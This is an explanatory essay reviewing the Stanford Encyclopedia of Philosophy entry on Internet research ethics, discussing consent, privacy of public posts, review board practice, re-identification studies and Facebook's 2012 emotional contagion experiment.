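# The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Entry on Internet Research Ethics, by Elizabeth Buchanan and Michael Zimmer

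## What is the entry, and what does it set out to do?

Internet research ethics deals with what researchers owe to people when gathering data through the internet or studying what people do on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* is a long survey of the field by the American scholars Elizabeth Buchanan and Michael Zimmer. They first published it on 22 June 2012 and last revised it in July 2025.

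The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a free online reference work that began at Stanford University in 1995. According to its description of its publishing model, an expert or group of experts keeps each entry up to date, and an editorial board referees new entries and substantial updates before they go online. The encyclopedia also archives a fixed edition every quarter, so readers can cite the text as it stood at a given date. The entry on Internet research ethics is signed, and Elizabeth Buchanan and Michael Zimmer have been responsible for it for thirteen years.

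Buchanan and Zimmer both helped create the field they describe. Buchanan, of the University of Rhode Island, studied philosophy and English before she turned to library and information science. She produced one of the first scholarly handbooks on internet research ethics, according to *Elizabeth Buchanan, PhD, CIP*, a biography on the site of the CITI Program, which trains researchers and research ethics committees. When PRIM&R, a US association for people who oversee research ethics, interviewed her, she was vice-chair of a research ethics committee at the University of Wisconsin-Stout and ran the ethics centre there. Zimmer, a privacy scholar at Marquette University, became known in this area for a 2010 critique of a Harvard project that collected students' Facebook profiles. He and the anthropologist Katharina Kinder-Kurlanda later edited an anthology, *Internet Research Ethics for the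 Social Age* (2017), to which Buchanan contributed a short history of the field. Buchanan and Zimmer often cite their own surveys and criticisms in the entry, which makes it an insiders' account.

The entry's initial aims were modest. Zimmer wrote on his own site that he hoped a place in such a well-known publication would make more people aware of the issues. In *Resource on "Internet Research Ethics" in SEP*, he told the Association of Internet Researchers, a scholarly society with its own ethics guide, that the article "intends to be descriptive in nature, not for providing specific guidance." Most of the text is descriptive, but the 2025 version also gives some guidance: researchers must make recruitment notices clear, consent forms should mention cloud storage, and companies urgently need ethical frameworks that go beyond regulating themselves.

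### The rules it starts from

Those opinions concern rules that grew out of medicine and some of its worst episodes. Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which made voluntary consent essential. The World Medical Association adopted its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. In the United States the notorious case was the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service watched syphilis take its course in rural Black men in Alabama from 1932 to 1972. It left them untreated while they believed the government was giving them free health care. Partly in response, Buchanan and Zimmer write, the federal health department issued basic regulations for research on people, and in 1979 a national commission published the Belmont Report.

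The Belmont Report gives three principles for all such research: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Buchanan and Zimmer list them without explaining them, which makes this part difficult for newcomers. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. The requirement for informed consent comes from this principle. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it.

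A sociologist might want to study how people with chronic insomnia advise one another on a large online forum. Under the principle of respect for persons, she has a reason to ask their permission first. Under beneficence, she has to consider that an employer might recognise the member who wrote about his sleeping pills. Under justice, she has to consider whether she picked these people because the question concerns them or because their posts were easy to get.

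US agencies put the principles into practice through the Common Rule, a federal policy they codified in 1991 so that they would all protect research subjects in the same way. A revised version took effect on 19 July 2018. In its preamble, the agencies acknowledged that the internet and mobile technology had opened new areas of research, but they changed little in the rule itself that bears on internet studies and have never issued formal guidance on the subject. Much therefore depends on how people interpret the rule's definition of a "human subject", which was not written with online forums in mind.

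A review board examines a researcher's plan before the work starts and can approve it, ask for changes or turn it down. It continues to oversee the study once it is under way. Americans call this committee an institutional review board, or IRB; Buchanan and Zimmer mostly use "research ethics board". In the United States, some low-risk studies are exempt or get a quicker, "expedited" review, while others go before the full board. If the sociologist's project counts as research on human subjects, a US board must approve even the notice she posts to find volunteers.

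Boards were slow to take an interest in the internet. In a 2008 survey of US boards by Buchanan and Charles Ess, a philosopher who had led work on the Association's first ethics guidelines, fewer than half named internet research as a concern, and 6% had guidelines or a checklist for it. By 2015, 93% of boards in a survey agreed that online data raised distinct ethical issues, but only 55% thought their board well versed in the technical side of collecting it. In a 2019 study of boards at 77 US institutions, a quarter felt prepared to judge projects that relied on big data. These surveys asked different questions and relied on boards' views of themselves, so their results can't be read as a trend. They do suggest that boards recognized the ethical issues well before they had the expertise to assess them.

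### Tool and venue

Buchanan and Zimmer define internet research ethics as "the analysis of ethical issues and application of research ethics principles" in research on and in the internet, a definition they take from earlier work by Buchanan, Ess and the Association of Internet Researchers. Internet research includes collecting information through an online tool such as a survey, studying how people use the internet or what they do in online environments, and using online datasets. In 2013 a federal advisory committee added a longer list of examples, including recruitment through social media and interventions that try to change users' behaviour. By 2025 Buchanan and Zimmer also included data from phones and wearable devices, studies of recommendation algorithms, and the large datasets that developers use to train machine learning models.

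The entry's definition of internet research is very broad. Buchanan and Zimmer open by saying that hardly any research escapes the internet's influence, and under their definition a chemist who downloads a table of boiling points is doing internet research. Buchanan had doubts by 2017, when she wrote in a chapter for Zimmer and Kinder-Kurlanda that the old definition had "suited the times" but that internet research had since become too varied for any one discipline to define. The definition covers what counts as internet research, and other ideas are needed to decide which of those studies raise an ethical problem.

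The entry distinguishes between the internet as a research tool and as a research venue. Researchers use it as a tool when they send out an online questionnaire or use a search engine or digital archive. It is a venue when they study what happens there, such as in a discussion forum or multiplayer game. Annette Markham, an early ethnographer of online life, makes the same point in *Internet Communication as a Tool for Qualitative Research*, calling the internet both a research tool and "a context worthy of research." Review boards dealt with it mainly as a tool. *Setting the Norms of Internet-based Survey Research* (Social Science Space, 2019) describes a survey of 750 US boards by Buchanan and Erin Hvizdak, in which 94% of respondents named online surveys as the kind of internet research they reviewed most often.

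Buchanan and Zimmer also cite a distinction from Heather Kitchin's 2008 book on Canadian research policy. In non-intrusive research, the researcher reads or collects what is already on a site without changing it. In engaged research, the researcher intervenes in the site and involves the people who use it. Buchanan and Zimmer present this as another way of conceiving the split between tool and venue, but the two distinctions do not quite match. The forum is the sociologist's venue whether she joins the insomnia threads and asks questions, which is engaged research, or only reads them, which is non-intrusive. A survey uses the internet as a tool, yet it is highly engaged because it involves asking people questions.

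Kitchin's distinction is the more useful of the two for deciding when to think about protecting people, because it depends on what the researcher does to them. But it doesn't measure harm, since silently copying every post on the forum could hurt a member far more than asking a polite question. Heidi McKee and James Porter, whom Buchanan and Zimmer also cite, allow for this by placing studies on a continuum between research on texts and research on persons. They consider the degree of interaction, how public the material is, how sensitive the topic is and how vulnerable the people are.

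Social media make both distinctions hard to apply. On a platform like Facebook or X, a researcher can recruit, collect data, analyse it and publish the results without leaving the site. Suppose the sociologist uses the insomnia forum as a tool by posting a call for volunteers there. Some members reply to sign up and others to complain about being studied, and their replies become part of the conversation she came to observe. She then downloads two years of threads through the platform's data interface. Downloading is non-intrusive by Kitchin's test, but the archive includes the argument she started, the words of people who refused to take part, and old posts by volunteers who agreed only to a survey.

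The platform is also involved. A sociologist who taped interviews and kept them in a locked cabinet had no such third party to deal with, but this researcher had to accept the platform's terms of service to get her data. Buchanan and Zimmer point out that such arrangements often mean the research team no longer has sole ownership of its data.

Buchanan divides these changes into three phases: the internet as a tool from the late 1990s, then social media, then big data. The dates are loose, since the entry has social media research running from about 2006 to 2014 and big data taking off around 2012, while her 2017 chapter has them starting in about 2005 and 2010. In the first phase, people usually had to do something deliberate to take part in a study, such as filling in a form or talking to an interviewer. Now a member of the insomnia forum can end up in a dataset just by posting.

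### New problems, or old ones in a new place?

Internet researchers took over from computer ethics the question of whether all this amounts to a new kind of ethical problem. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor argued that computers are special because they are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between. Computers therefore spread everywhere and change the activities they are used in. Moor's example is elections. At first computers counted votes. By 1984 US television networks were using them to announce the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting, and the question changed from how efficiently a computer counts to what a fair election is.

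Changes of this sort leave what Moor calls a policy vacuum, where no rule exists or the existing ones seem inadequate. Conceptual confusion often lies behind it. Nobody can write a policy to protect software, for instance, before deciding whether a program is more like an idea, a text or a process. Moor does not think every wrong that involves a computer raises this problem. Ordinary law and ethics can deal with a burglar who steals office computers, for example.

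The insomnia study could involve both sorts of case. If the sociologist guessed a member's password and read his private messages, she would be like Moor's burglar. Copying two years of posts that anyone could have read is more of a muddle. Researchers have long observed people in public parks without asking, and by that analogy she may copy the posts without asking. But people in a park don't leave a searchable transcript, and Buchanan and Zimmer warn that being visible online does not necessarily imply consent.

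Other writers have seen these problems as less new. Joseph Walther, a communication researcher, argued in 2002 that several early warnings about internet studies did not apply, given existing US regulations and the methods researchers actually used. The philosopher Dag Elgesem took a middle position the same year. He thought the problems of online research were, at one level, very similar to those of ordinary social science, but that some were unique to online research, and that researchers online could not assume a simple line between private and public.

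More recently, Salwén (2021) defended the old principles in *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet*. Håkan Salwén, a philosopher at Stockholm University, responds to critics such as the sociologist Katrin Tiidenberg, who holds that review boards have turned the Belmont principles into guidelines too opaque, inconsistent and simple for the dilemmas of internet research. He defends general norms, such as sharing one's data and protecting research subjects from harm, as prima facie norms. Each gives a real reason to act, but a stronger reason can outweigh it. For example, someone who has promised to visit a friend and passes a road accident should help the injured. The promise is still a reason to visit, and the two norms do not contradict each other. Similarly, a researcher can have a reason to share her archive with colleagues and a reason to keep it locked up, and she can weigh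 them.

Salwén is right that conflict between norms doesn't prove that they fail to guide. But his defence helps the sociologist less than it seems to. "Protect research subjects" gives her a reason only if she knows whether the man who complained under her post is one, and that is the kind of muddle Moor had in mind. Salwén also sets aside the specific requirements of review boards, which cause much of the practical trouble. It seems most plausible that the principles carry over well enough, but that the concepts that determine when they apply, such as "subject", "private" and "public", need new work.

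Buchanan and Zimmer report the debate without taking a side, though they later refer to "novel ethical questions" facing researchers and boards. Buchanan went further in her chapter for Zimmer and Kinder-Kurlanda, where she noted that the three Belmont principles came from biomedical research and asked whether their prevalence had "clouded clarity" about the ethics of internet research. Her question also applies to her own survey of the field, which relies on the same principles.

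The entry is light on moral theory for a philosophy encyclopedia. Buchanan and Zimmer name four approaches that have contributed to the field: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which starts from duties and rights; virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do; and feminist ethics, which in this field has often meant attention to care and relationships. But they do not apply any of them to a case. They say that the policy and regulation of human subjects research shape the entry, and they usually argue by stating what a rule requires and then describing an online case it does not fit. They could have used more theory, since Ess, in the foreword to the 2017 anthology, describes feminist and virtue ethics as increasingly important to the field, even among engineers. The regulatory approach is more useful to a researcher who has to comply with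 the rules than to a reader who wants to know why the sociologist would wrong anyone by copying posts that the rules leave unprotected.

Buchanan and Zimmer's *Internet Research Ethics* (2025), as revised on 13 July 2025, has five parts. The first three cover definitions, the regulation of research on human subjects, and the field's history since the 1990s. The fourth, by far the longest, covers privacy, recruitment, informed consent, cloud platforms, big data and research inside companies. The fifth is a brief conclusion.

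## Does research on public posts count as research on people?

Under US rules, the answer depends on what the researcher does and what kind of information she gets. The Common Rule treats a living person as a human subject if a researcher obtains information by interacting with him or intervening in his life, and uses it. Any communication counts as interaction, and intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for the research. The rule also covers people the researcher never contacts if she obtains or uses identifiable private information about them. Information is identifiable if she knows whose it is or can readily find out.

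If the sociologist asks a question in the insomnia threads and analyses the replies, the members who answer are human subjects, however public the forum is. If she just copies old threads, the people who wrote them are human subjects only if their posts are both identifiable and private. Many posts are identifiable because people often use the same username on several sites, so most of the argument is about what counts as private.

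Under the Common Rule, two kinds of information are private. One is information about behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. The other is information that someone gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to become public, such as a medical record. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Buchanan and Zimmer examine an inference from this definition, common among researchers and review boards, that if users cannot reasonably expect to go unobserved, their posts are not private information and the protections do not apply. Some would extend this reasoning to almost everything people do online, because websites routinely log it.

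Under the rule's definition, information is private if users can expect either to be unobserved or to have the information kept out of public view. Buchanan and Zimmer write as if losing just one of these expectations makes data no longer private, so the inference is weaker than it looks for logs and closed groups. A patient knows that her doctor is writing down what she says, yet the rule gives a medical record as its example of private information. Likewise, a website's logging does not by itself stop messages in a members-only support group from being private. The definition also begins with "includes", which leaves room for other kinds of private information.

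The inference is much stronger for a post on an open forum. Anyone can read it, and the man who wrote about his sleeping pills presumably hoped that people would. Elsewhere, Buchanan and Zimmer write that avatars and other online representations count as human subjects if a researcher obtains personally identifiable information about living people. This omits the requirement that the information be private, without which every blogger who signs her name would be a human subject.

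### Do users know who is watching?

Buchanan and Zimmer's main reply is that posting something visibly is different from consenting to its use in research, and that users often misjudge who can see their posts. On social media, people have to group friends, lovers and colleagues together as "friends". They may misunderstand the privacy settings, or a redesign may expose a post they had restricted. A researcher who finds the post later can't tell what its author intended.

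*Go Away* (Hudson and Bruckman 2004) describes the best-known experiment on this question. The two Georgia Tech computer scientists entered chatrooms on the ICQ network over two weeks in March 2003, using the name "Chat_Study". They sampled 525 rooms and analysed the 137 that had a moderator and an active conversation. In some rooms they said nothing. In others they announced that they were recording, and in some of these they also offered to leave people out on request or asked for volunteers. The university's review board approved the study, which involved 2,260 usernames and deceived people without their consent.

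When the researchers posted no message, moderators removed them from 29% of the rooms. When they posted one, moderators removed them from 63%, and the wording of the message made no significant difference. When the researchers asked for volunteers, 4 of 766 people agreed, and when they offered an opt-out, 2 of 443 took it.

This hostility is hard to interpret. Of the 77 messages that came with an ejection, 13 complained about spam or advertising and only 10 explicitly objected to being studied. Hudson and Bruckman acknowledge that they can't separate dislike of research from dislike of being asked. The effect of room size is better evidence that people felt the rooms were private, since the likelihood of ejection halved with every 13 extra people present. People in a small room may have felt they were among themselves, though they may also just have noticed strangers more easily.

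Buchanan and Zimmer cite a later paper on the same experiment, Hudson and Bruckman's *Using Empirical Data to Reason about Internet Research Ethics* (2005). Hudson and Bruckman treat the reactions as signs that people expected privacy, which conflicted with how public the rooms were. They also quote a test from *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 Supreme Court case about a tapped public telephone. Under this test, a person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to accept the expectation as reasonable. The ejections can show only that people expected privacy. Hudson and Bruckman give arguments both ways on whether that expectation was reasonable. The rooms were plainly open to anyone, but many studies had found that people online behave as if they were in private, and the medium seems to encourage it.

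I think the second argument has some force, because a mistake is easier to excuse when a technology leads most of its users to make it than when one person is careless. But the argument applies better to a chatroom in 2003, where messages scrolled out of view, than to a forum whose members search its archive every day.

Hudson and Bruckman concluded that recording chatrooms usually is research on human subjects, because usernames and internet addresses can identify people. That shows chat logs are identifiable, but does little to show they are private. Even so, they advised that a board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate. They thought most chatroom studies could meet the impracticability condition, because asking for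 consent had gone so badly.

Twitter users were more relaxed in a survey that Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes ran in July 2016. They paid people $1.50 each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to answer questions about the use of tweets in research. Of the 268 respondents they reported on, all of whom had a public main account, 61% had not known that researchers used tweets, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. About 43% believed that researchers were not allowed to, mostly because they thought it would break the rules of research ethics.

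Yet few respondents seemed to want to keep researchers away. Asked whether they would let a university researcher use a tweet, 53% said yes, 14% said no and the rest said it would depend. Only 29% would have opted out of all academic research. The sample was not random and was nearly all American. Respondents had also read in the survey that researchers usually don't inform the people they study, which may have made permission seem more important. Another hundred people with protected accounts, whom Fiesler and Proferes left out of the main results, were less favourable throughout.

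These results support Buchanan and Zimmer's claim that users don't know what happens to their posts. But the results don't show that public tweets are private information under the Common Rule. Someone who tweets publicly may not expect researchers to read her tweets, but she does expect to be observed, and the rule's definition concerns observation and recording by anyone.

The newest study in this part of the entry is *Remember the Human*, by Fiesler, Zimmer and colleagues (2024). It reviews 134 papers that used data from Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, and included some discussion of ethics. The review found gaps even in these papers and made recommendations for working with such data. Buchanan and Zimmer use it to argue that researchers who rely on Reddit being public should also consider users' expectations, community norms and the harm of taking posts out of their original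 setting. The review is about what researchers write, so it can't confirm what users expect. It also covers unusually conscientious researchers, since Proferes and colleagues (2021) found that 86% of Reddit studies didn't mention ethics review.

### Contextual integrity

Zimmer uses the theory of contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum, instead of asking whether data is public or private. She holds that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. These norms cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can violate privacy even if nobody learns a secret.

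On the insomnia forum, a man tells fellow sufferers about his pills on the understanding that they will use the information to help him or themselves. If the sociologist copies his post into a dataset and shares it with colleagues, the same information goes to new people on new terms. She then has to ask whether the forum's members would accept the change and, if not, whether there is an important enough reason to make it anyway.

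In his 2010 article "But the Data Is Already Public", Zimmer criticised the defence quoted in the title. The Harvard researchers had used student assistants to download other students' Facebook profiles. At the time, students could limit their profiles to people at their own university, so some of the "public" data may have been visible to the assistants but not to the world. Even a profile that anyone could open had been written for friends and classmates, and publishing it in a research dataset moved it into a new context. By 2018 Zimmer was recommending contextual integrity as a general guide for researchers and boards.

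Fiesler and Proferes's survey gives the theory better support than Zimmer's own examples do. They asked the same people how they would feel about the use of a tweet in different circumstances:

| If a researcher used your tweet… | Very or somewhat uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| along with millions of others | 21% |
| along with a few dozen others | 47% |
| and quoted it anonymously | 26% |
| and quoted it with your Twitter name | 56% |
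| after you had deleted it | 64% |
| without informing you at all | 67% |

The tweet is equally public in all these cases except the one where it was deleted, so a division between public and private can't explain the answers. Contextual integrity can explain them because the cases differ in where the tweet goes and on what terms.

The theory is harder to turn into a rule for researchers. If most users have never heard of research on tweets, there may be no settled norm about it to follow. Norms can also protect people who don't deserve it. Members of a forum that organises harassment would surely object to being studied, but their objection is a poor reason not to study them. Nissenbaum allows for this by accepting that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves important values better than the old one. But the researcher then has to make that moral judgement herself.

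### The case for treating posts as text

Many scholars disagree with this starting point. Hudson and Bruckman describe how researchers reach different conclusions by comparing the internet to different things. If it is like a public square, they may watch people and report on them in general terms. If it is like a living room, they need permission. If it is like a newspaper's letters page, they need no permission but should credit the author rather than hide his name.

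The comparison with a public square or park has real advantages. Researchers can apply it without guessing what millions of strangers expect, and nobody can veto criticism of what they said in public. Heather Kitchin took a similar view. Buchanan and Zimmer use her distinction between engaged and non-intrusive research. According to *Digital ethnography*, an article on the ethics of studying the QAnon conspiracy movement, she held that non-intrusive research on open web pages was not research on human subjects and that boards should not review it. Her guidelines heavily influenced Canadian boards.

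Buchanan and Zimmer accept part of this. They write that most boards treat an open blog as published text, which a researcher can use without consent. They say the park analogy is appropriate for some places online but not all, depending on the context, the sensitivity of the data, and what participants intend and expect. *Privacy in Public?* (2023), an essay on research with social media data, adds that posts are permanent and searchable, so someone can always reinterpret them later in a different context. This is a good objection to quoting an old post about sleeping pills word for word, but a less convincing one to counting how many posts mention them.

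Michele White, a scholar of online culture, went further in 2002, objecting to regulations that favoured some disciplines' assumptions and restricted research in the arts and humanities. She wrote that an early report on internet research by the American Association for the Advancement of Science "confuses physical individuals with constructed materials and human subjects with composite cultural works." On her view, studying a web page may be no more research on a person than studying a novel is.

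Brenda Danet's work shows where White has a point. Danet studied people who traded pictures made of keyboard characters in chatrooms, and she published their online names so that they would get credit for their art. Hiding the names to protect them would have done them a disservice. But Sheana Bull and Mary McFarlane recorded chatrooms that typically catered to gay men and women, to see how often people arranged to meet for sex and whether they discussed HIV. They first obtained a legal certificate that let them refuse to give the data to a court, and they destroyed the logs after coding the conversations. Both studies used text from chatrooms, but it would be very strange to treat the second as literary criticism.

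McKee and Porter's scale from text to person can distinguish these cases. The closer a study is to the person end, the stronger the case for consent. Danet's artists were showing off their work, so her study falls near the text end despite the live conversation around it. Bull and McFarlane's is near the person end. The insomnia study is somewhere between them, even if the sociologist never posts. The scale doesn't specify how to weigh interaction against sensitivity, so two careful people could still place her study differently.

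In 2008 the American Historical Association argued that oral history, which relies on recorded interviews, should be "explicitly exempted" from review. Buchanan and Zimmer reply that putting interviews online could later damage someone's reputation or finances. That risk is real, but they don't mention that the revised Common Rule largely granted the historians' request. Since 2018 it has excluded oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship from its definition of research when they focus directly on the specific people the information is about. A historian who interviews a named blogger about her life may therefore need no review, while a sociologist who interviews fifty bloggers to find general patterns still falls under the rule.

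Buchanan and Zimmer give less space to the sceptics than to the sceptics' critics. They list Jim Thomas's 2004 chapter, subtitled "Facing the Challenge of Overzealous Oversight", in their bibliography but never discuss it. Readers therefore learn a good deal about what review boards might miss but little about the problems excessive review might cause.

### Two positions in one entry

Later in the entry, Buchanan and Zimmer report general agreement in the United States that researchers don't need individual consent to use public data such as posts on X. This can be reconciled with their earlier warning that visibility does not imply consent if the agreement is about what the regulations require and the warning is about what researchers owe to people. *A Call for a Public Health Agenda for Social Media Research* similarly says that some studies fall outside the federal definition and need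 no consent, but that researchers should still know that users may not want to be studied.

Buchanan and Zimmer would have helped readers by saying this directly. Their support for the general agreement is also thin, because the recommendations they mention date from 2002, four years before Twitter existed. If consent is unnecessary, they need to say more about what should replace it. Fiesler and Proferes suggest that researchers avoid quoting tweets word for word unless they have a good reason, because a search may lead back to the author. They also suggest telling people about a study and letting them withdraw.

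A more radical proposal came from research on computer security, where researchers can affect thousands of people without interviewing any of them. In 2012 Katherine Carpenter and David Dittrich urged boards to consider "human harming research" instead of human subjects research, and to base their review more on risk than on consent. Buchanan made a similar argument that year in a paper with John Aycock, Scott Dexter and Dittrich. This seems right for the sociologist's archive, where the worst outcome is that an employer recognises someone. But harm is no easier to define than privacy. In *It's the Wild, Wild West* (2020), an interview study, board members found it hard to identify the direct harms of research with digital data.

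### What review boards do

Boards have to decide such cases without an agreed theory, and their decisions differ. Zimmer and Chapman (2020), in *Ethical Review Boards and Pervasive Data Research*, gave US board members eleven imaginary projects and asked how their boards would probably classify each one. In the example Buchanan and Zimmer quote, researchers scrape public comments from newspaper websites to predict an election. They collect usernames, tell nobody and break the sites' terms of service, though they analyse the comments only in aggregate. According to the entry, 18% of respondents expected their board to call this exempt, 21% expected expedited review, 33% expected full review and 28% thought it wasn't human subjects research.

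The conference paper has slightly different figures, from 40 respondents. The entry's percentages would fit 39 people with one fewer answer of "exempt", so the discrepancy is probably trivial. Two other projects from the same survey are more revealing:

| Project | Not human subjects research | Exempt | Expedited | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping newspaper comments, against the terms of service | 27.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
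| Copying newspaper comments by hand, within the terms | 56.8% | 22.7% | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| Scraping a health forum and tweets to predict mental health, within the terms | 26.8% | 19.5% | 17.1% | 36.6% |

In both newspaper projects, the comments are public, the researchers collect usernames and nobody informs the commenters. If anything, the hand-copying project is more intrusive, because it looks at individuals' political views. Yet far fewer respondents expected it to go to the full board. Breaking a website's terms does not make a public comment private, so many respondents seem to have applied something other than the Common Rule's test. The researchers also collect the data differently in the two projects, so the terms may not explain the whole gap. But Zimmer and Chapman found that people who classified the scraping project quite differently from one another gave the terms of service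 as a key reason.

The health forum is the closest of the eleven to the insomnia study. It broke no terms of service, yet respondents were still spread across all four categories. Judging by the survey, one university could tell the sociologist that her plan needs no review, and another could tell her that the same plan must go before the full board.

The survey was small. It collected 77 usable answers from individual board members, who responded anonymously, and some may have sat on the same board. The entry therefore overstates the survey's coverage when it describes a study of boards at 77 institutions. The sample was also self-selected. PRIM&R published an open invitation to take part, and Gary Evans, who reported on the project, wrote that the team recruited by email and social media. Zimmer and Chapman give no response rate and probably could not have calculated one.

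The claim that only 25% felt prepared for big data also needs qualifying. That 25% agreed that their board's members were well versed in its *technical* aspects, while 47% thought members were well versed in the ethical ones. However, 70% reported no training sessions specific to this kind of research.

Buchanan and Zimmer give no source for their 2015 figures on how boards viewed online data. Evans attributes the same numbers to a 2017 study of 59 US boards. This is very probably a paper by Jessica Vitak, Proferes and colleagues that Buchanan and Zimmer list in their bibliography but never cite in the text. Fiesler and Proferes report another of its findings, that most respondents thought researchers did not need informed consent to collect public data. Even if the 59 boards were a random sample, the margin of error on the 55% who felt technically well versed would be about 13 percentage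 points. The 2008 survey went to over 700 boards, but Buchanan and Zimmer don't say how many replied.

Federal agencies could reduce the disagreement. The revised Common Rule required them to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" within a year and at least every four years after that, with help from experts in data matching and re-identification. Buchanan and Zimmer wrote that they had not done so as of July 2025, seven years after the rule took effect. The CITI Program still advises researchers to plan around the federal decision charts and established interpretations that many boards use. Because the rule names experts in matching and re-identification, a re-examination would probably concentrate on how easily someone can be identified. That would help with usernames, but boards would still have to decide whether a post that anyone can read is private.

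## What happens to consent in big data and company research?

Once a board decides that a study involves human subjects, the researcher normally needs their informed consent. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Buchanan and Zimmer treat consent as a process, of which a signature records only one moment. The researcher explains the study and its risks, makes sure people have understood, and keeps in touch with them as things change.

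The sociologist could get consent from ten members of the insomnia forum. She could explain the study to each of them, and if her funder later told her to deposit the interviews in a public archive, she could write to them and ask again. She can do almost none of this when she studies two years of threads by thousands of people, many of whom have left the forum.

### Consent on a screen

Buchanan and Zimmer describe several ways to get consent online. With a portal, the researcher emails a link to a page about the study, which participants read before clicking "I agree". This suits studies where an ethics board has waived the *documentation* of consent, so people must still agree but need not sign. In some cases, the board can waive the consent requirement altogether. Simon Rosser and colleagues, who ran an online programme to reduce HIV risk among men who have sex with men, recommend a "chunked"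 form, which people read and agree to one section at a time. Where rules require a signature, researchers use anything from a tick box to an encrypted digital signature, though their legal validity varies by country.

The chunked form comes closest to making consent a process because it slows people down, but they can still click without understanding it. People complete all these forms before the study, but many of the risks arise later. Early newsgroup users, for example, thought of their conversations as private until Google bought the archive DejaNews and made them searchable. Buchanan and Zimmer therefore want researchers to admit that they can't be sure how long data will last or who will get hold of it.

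They also want participants to understand that accepting a platform's terms of service is not consent to research. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, quote the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who says informed consent requires at least a description of the research, its foreseeable risks, someone to contact, and a way to opt out without penalty. The insomnia forum's terms would meet almost none of these requirements. They don't describe a particular study, so they can't cover its risks, and a member who objects can only leave the forum.

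### Why removing names is not enough

Researchers who can't get consent often offer anonymity instead. Buchanan and Zimmer argue that researchers can rarely deliver it, and cite work by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. In a 2002 paper, Sweeney described hospital records that a Massachusetts agency had released without the patients' names. The records still gave each patient's zip code, date of birth and sex. She paid $20 for the Cambridge voter roll, which listed the same three facts beside each voter's name.

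The state's governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the roll had his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of the three lived in his zip code. The hospital record with that birth date, sex and zip code was therefore Weld's. Sweeney estimated from census data that the same three facts would single out 87% of Americans.

Thousands of people share a zip code, so the zip code that Buchanan and Zimmer cite as the key in this case identifies someone only in combination with other details. That makes it hard to know what to delete. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that a combination of film ratings can also identify someone. They could single out 99% of the records in a Netflix dataset without names if they knew eight of a customer's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and the dates to within two weeks. A colleague who knew a man's town, his night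 shifts and the week his daughter was born could probably find his posts in an archive of the insomnia forum with no usernames.

The legal scholar Paul Ohm concluded in 2010 that any data with even the slightest use is potentially re-identifiable. This is too strong as a claim about all data, because the number of threads that mention sleeping pills is useful and nobody could use it to identify a member. Ohm's claim is much more plausible for records about individuals, the kind of data that big data researchers usually want to share. The sociologist can honestly promise confidentiality, meaning that she will control who sees the archive, but she shouldn't promise that the archive is anonymous.

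### Facebook's experiment on moods

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Adam Kramer of Facebook and two university researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, tested whether people catch moods from their friends' posts. For a week in January 2012, they altered the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. Software identified friends' posts that contained emotional words, then hid some of the positive ones from one group of users and some of the negative ones from another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden at a given viewing, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then counted emotional words in about three million posts.

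The effects were tiny. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own writing fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had similarly small effects in the opposite direction. The largest difference was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Even these differences may not reflect a change in mood, since people may just tone down a cheerful post when their friends seem gloomy.

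According to the paper, the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research." Buchanan and Zimmer reply that Facebook's terms ran to over 9,000 words, with only a passing reference to research. The journalist Kashmir Hill found that Facebook added the word "research" four months after the experiment. Even an earlier mention would not have told users that the company planned to hide their friends' posts to see how they reacted.

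No outside board judged the experiment before it ran, and there are two accounts of why. In the journal's later expression of concern, quoted on the US privacy group EPIC's page *Consumer Cases*, the authors explained that Cornell University's board did not review the project because Facebook ran it for internal purposes. But according to Retraction Watch, a site that follows problems with published research, the paper's editor, Susan Fiske, said the authors had told her that Cornell approved it as a "pre-existing dataset". On either account, academics could avoid review by letting a company collect the data. Grimmelmann reported in The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014) that Cornell had promised to apply the Common Rule only to federally funded research, so it may have been within the rules.

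Kramer and his colleagues made four points in their defence, which Puschmann and Bozdag summarise. The first was that users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages, but this is weak because users didn't know that anything was missing. The second was that the researchers hid only a very small percentage of content. That is hard to reconcile with a 90% chance of having an emotional post hidden, at least for users at that end of the range. The third was that Facebook always filters the feed. The fourth was that no human read the posts, which answers a complaint about privacy, when the main complaint was about manipulation.

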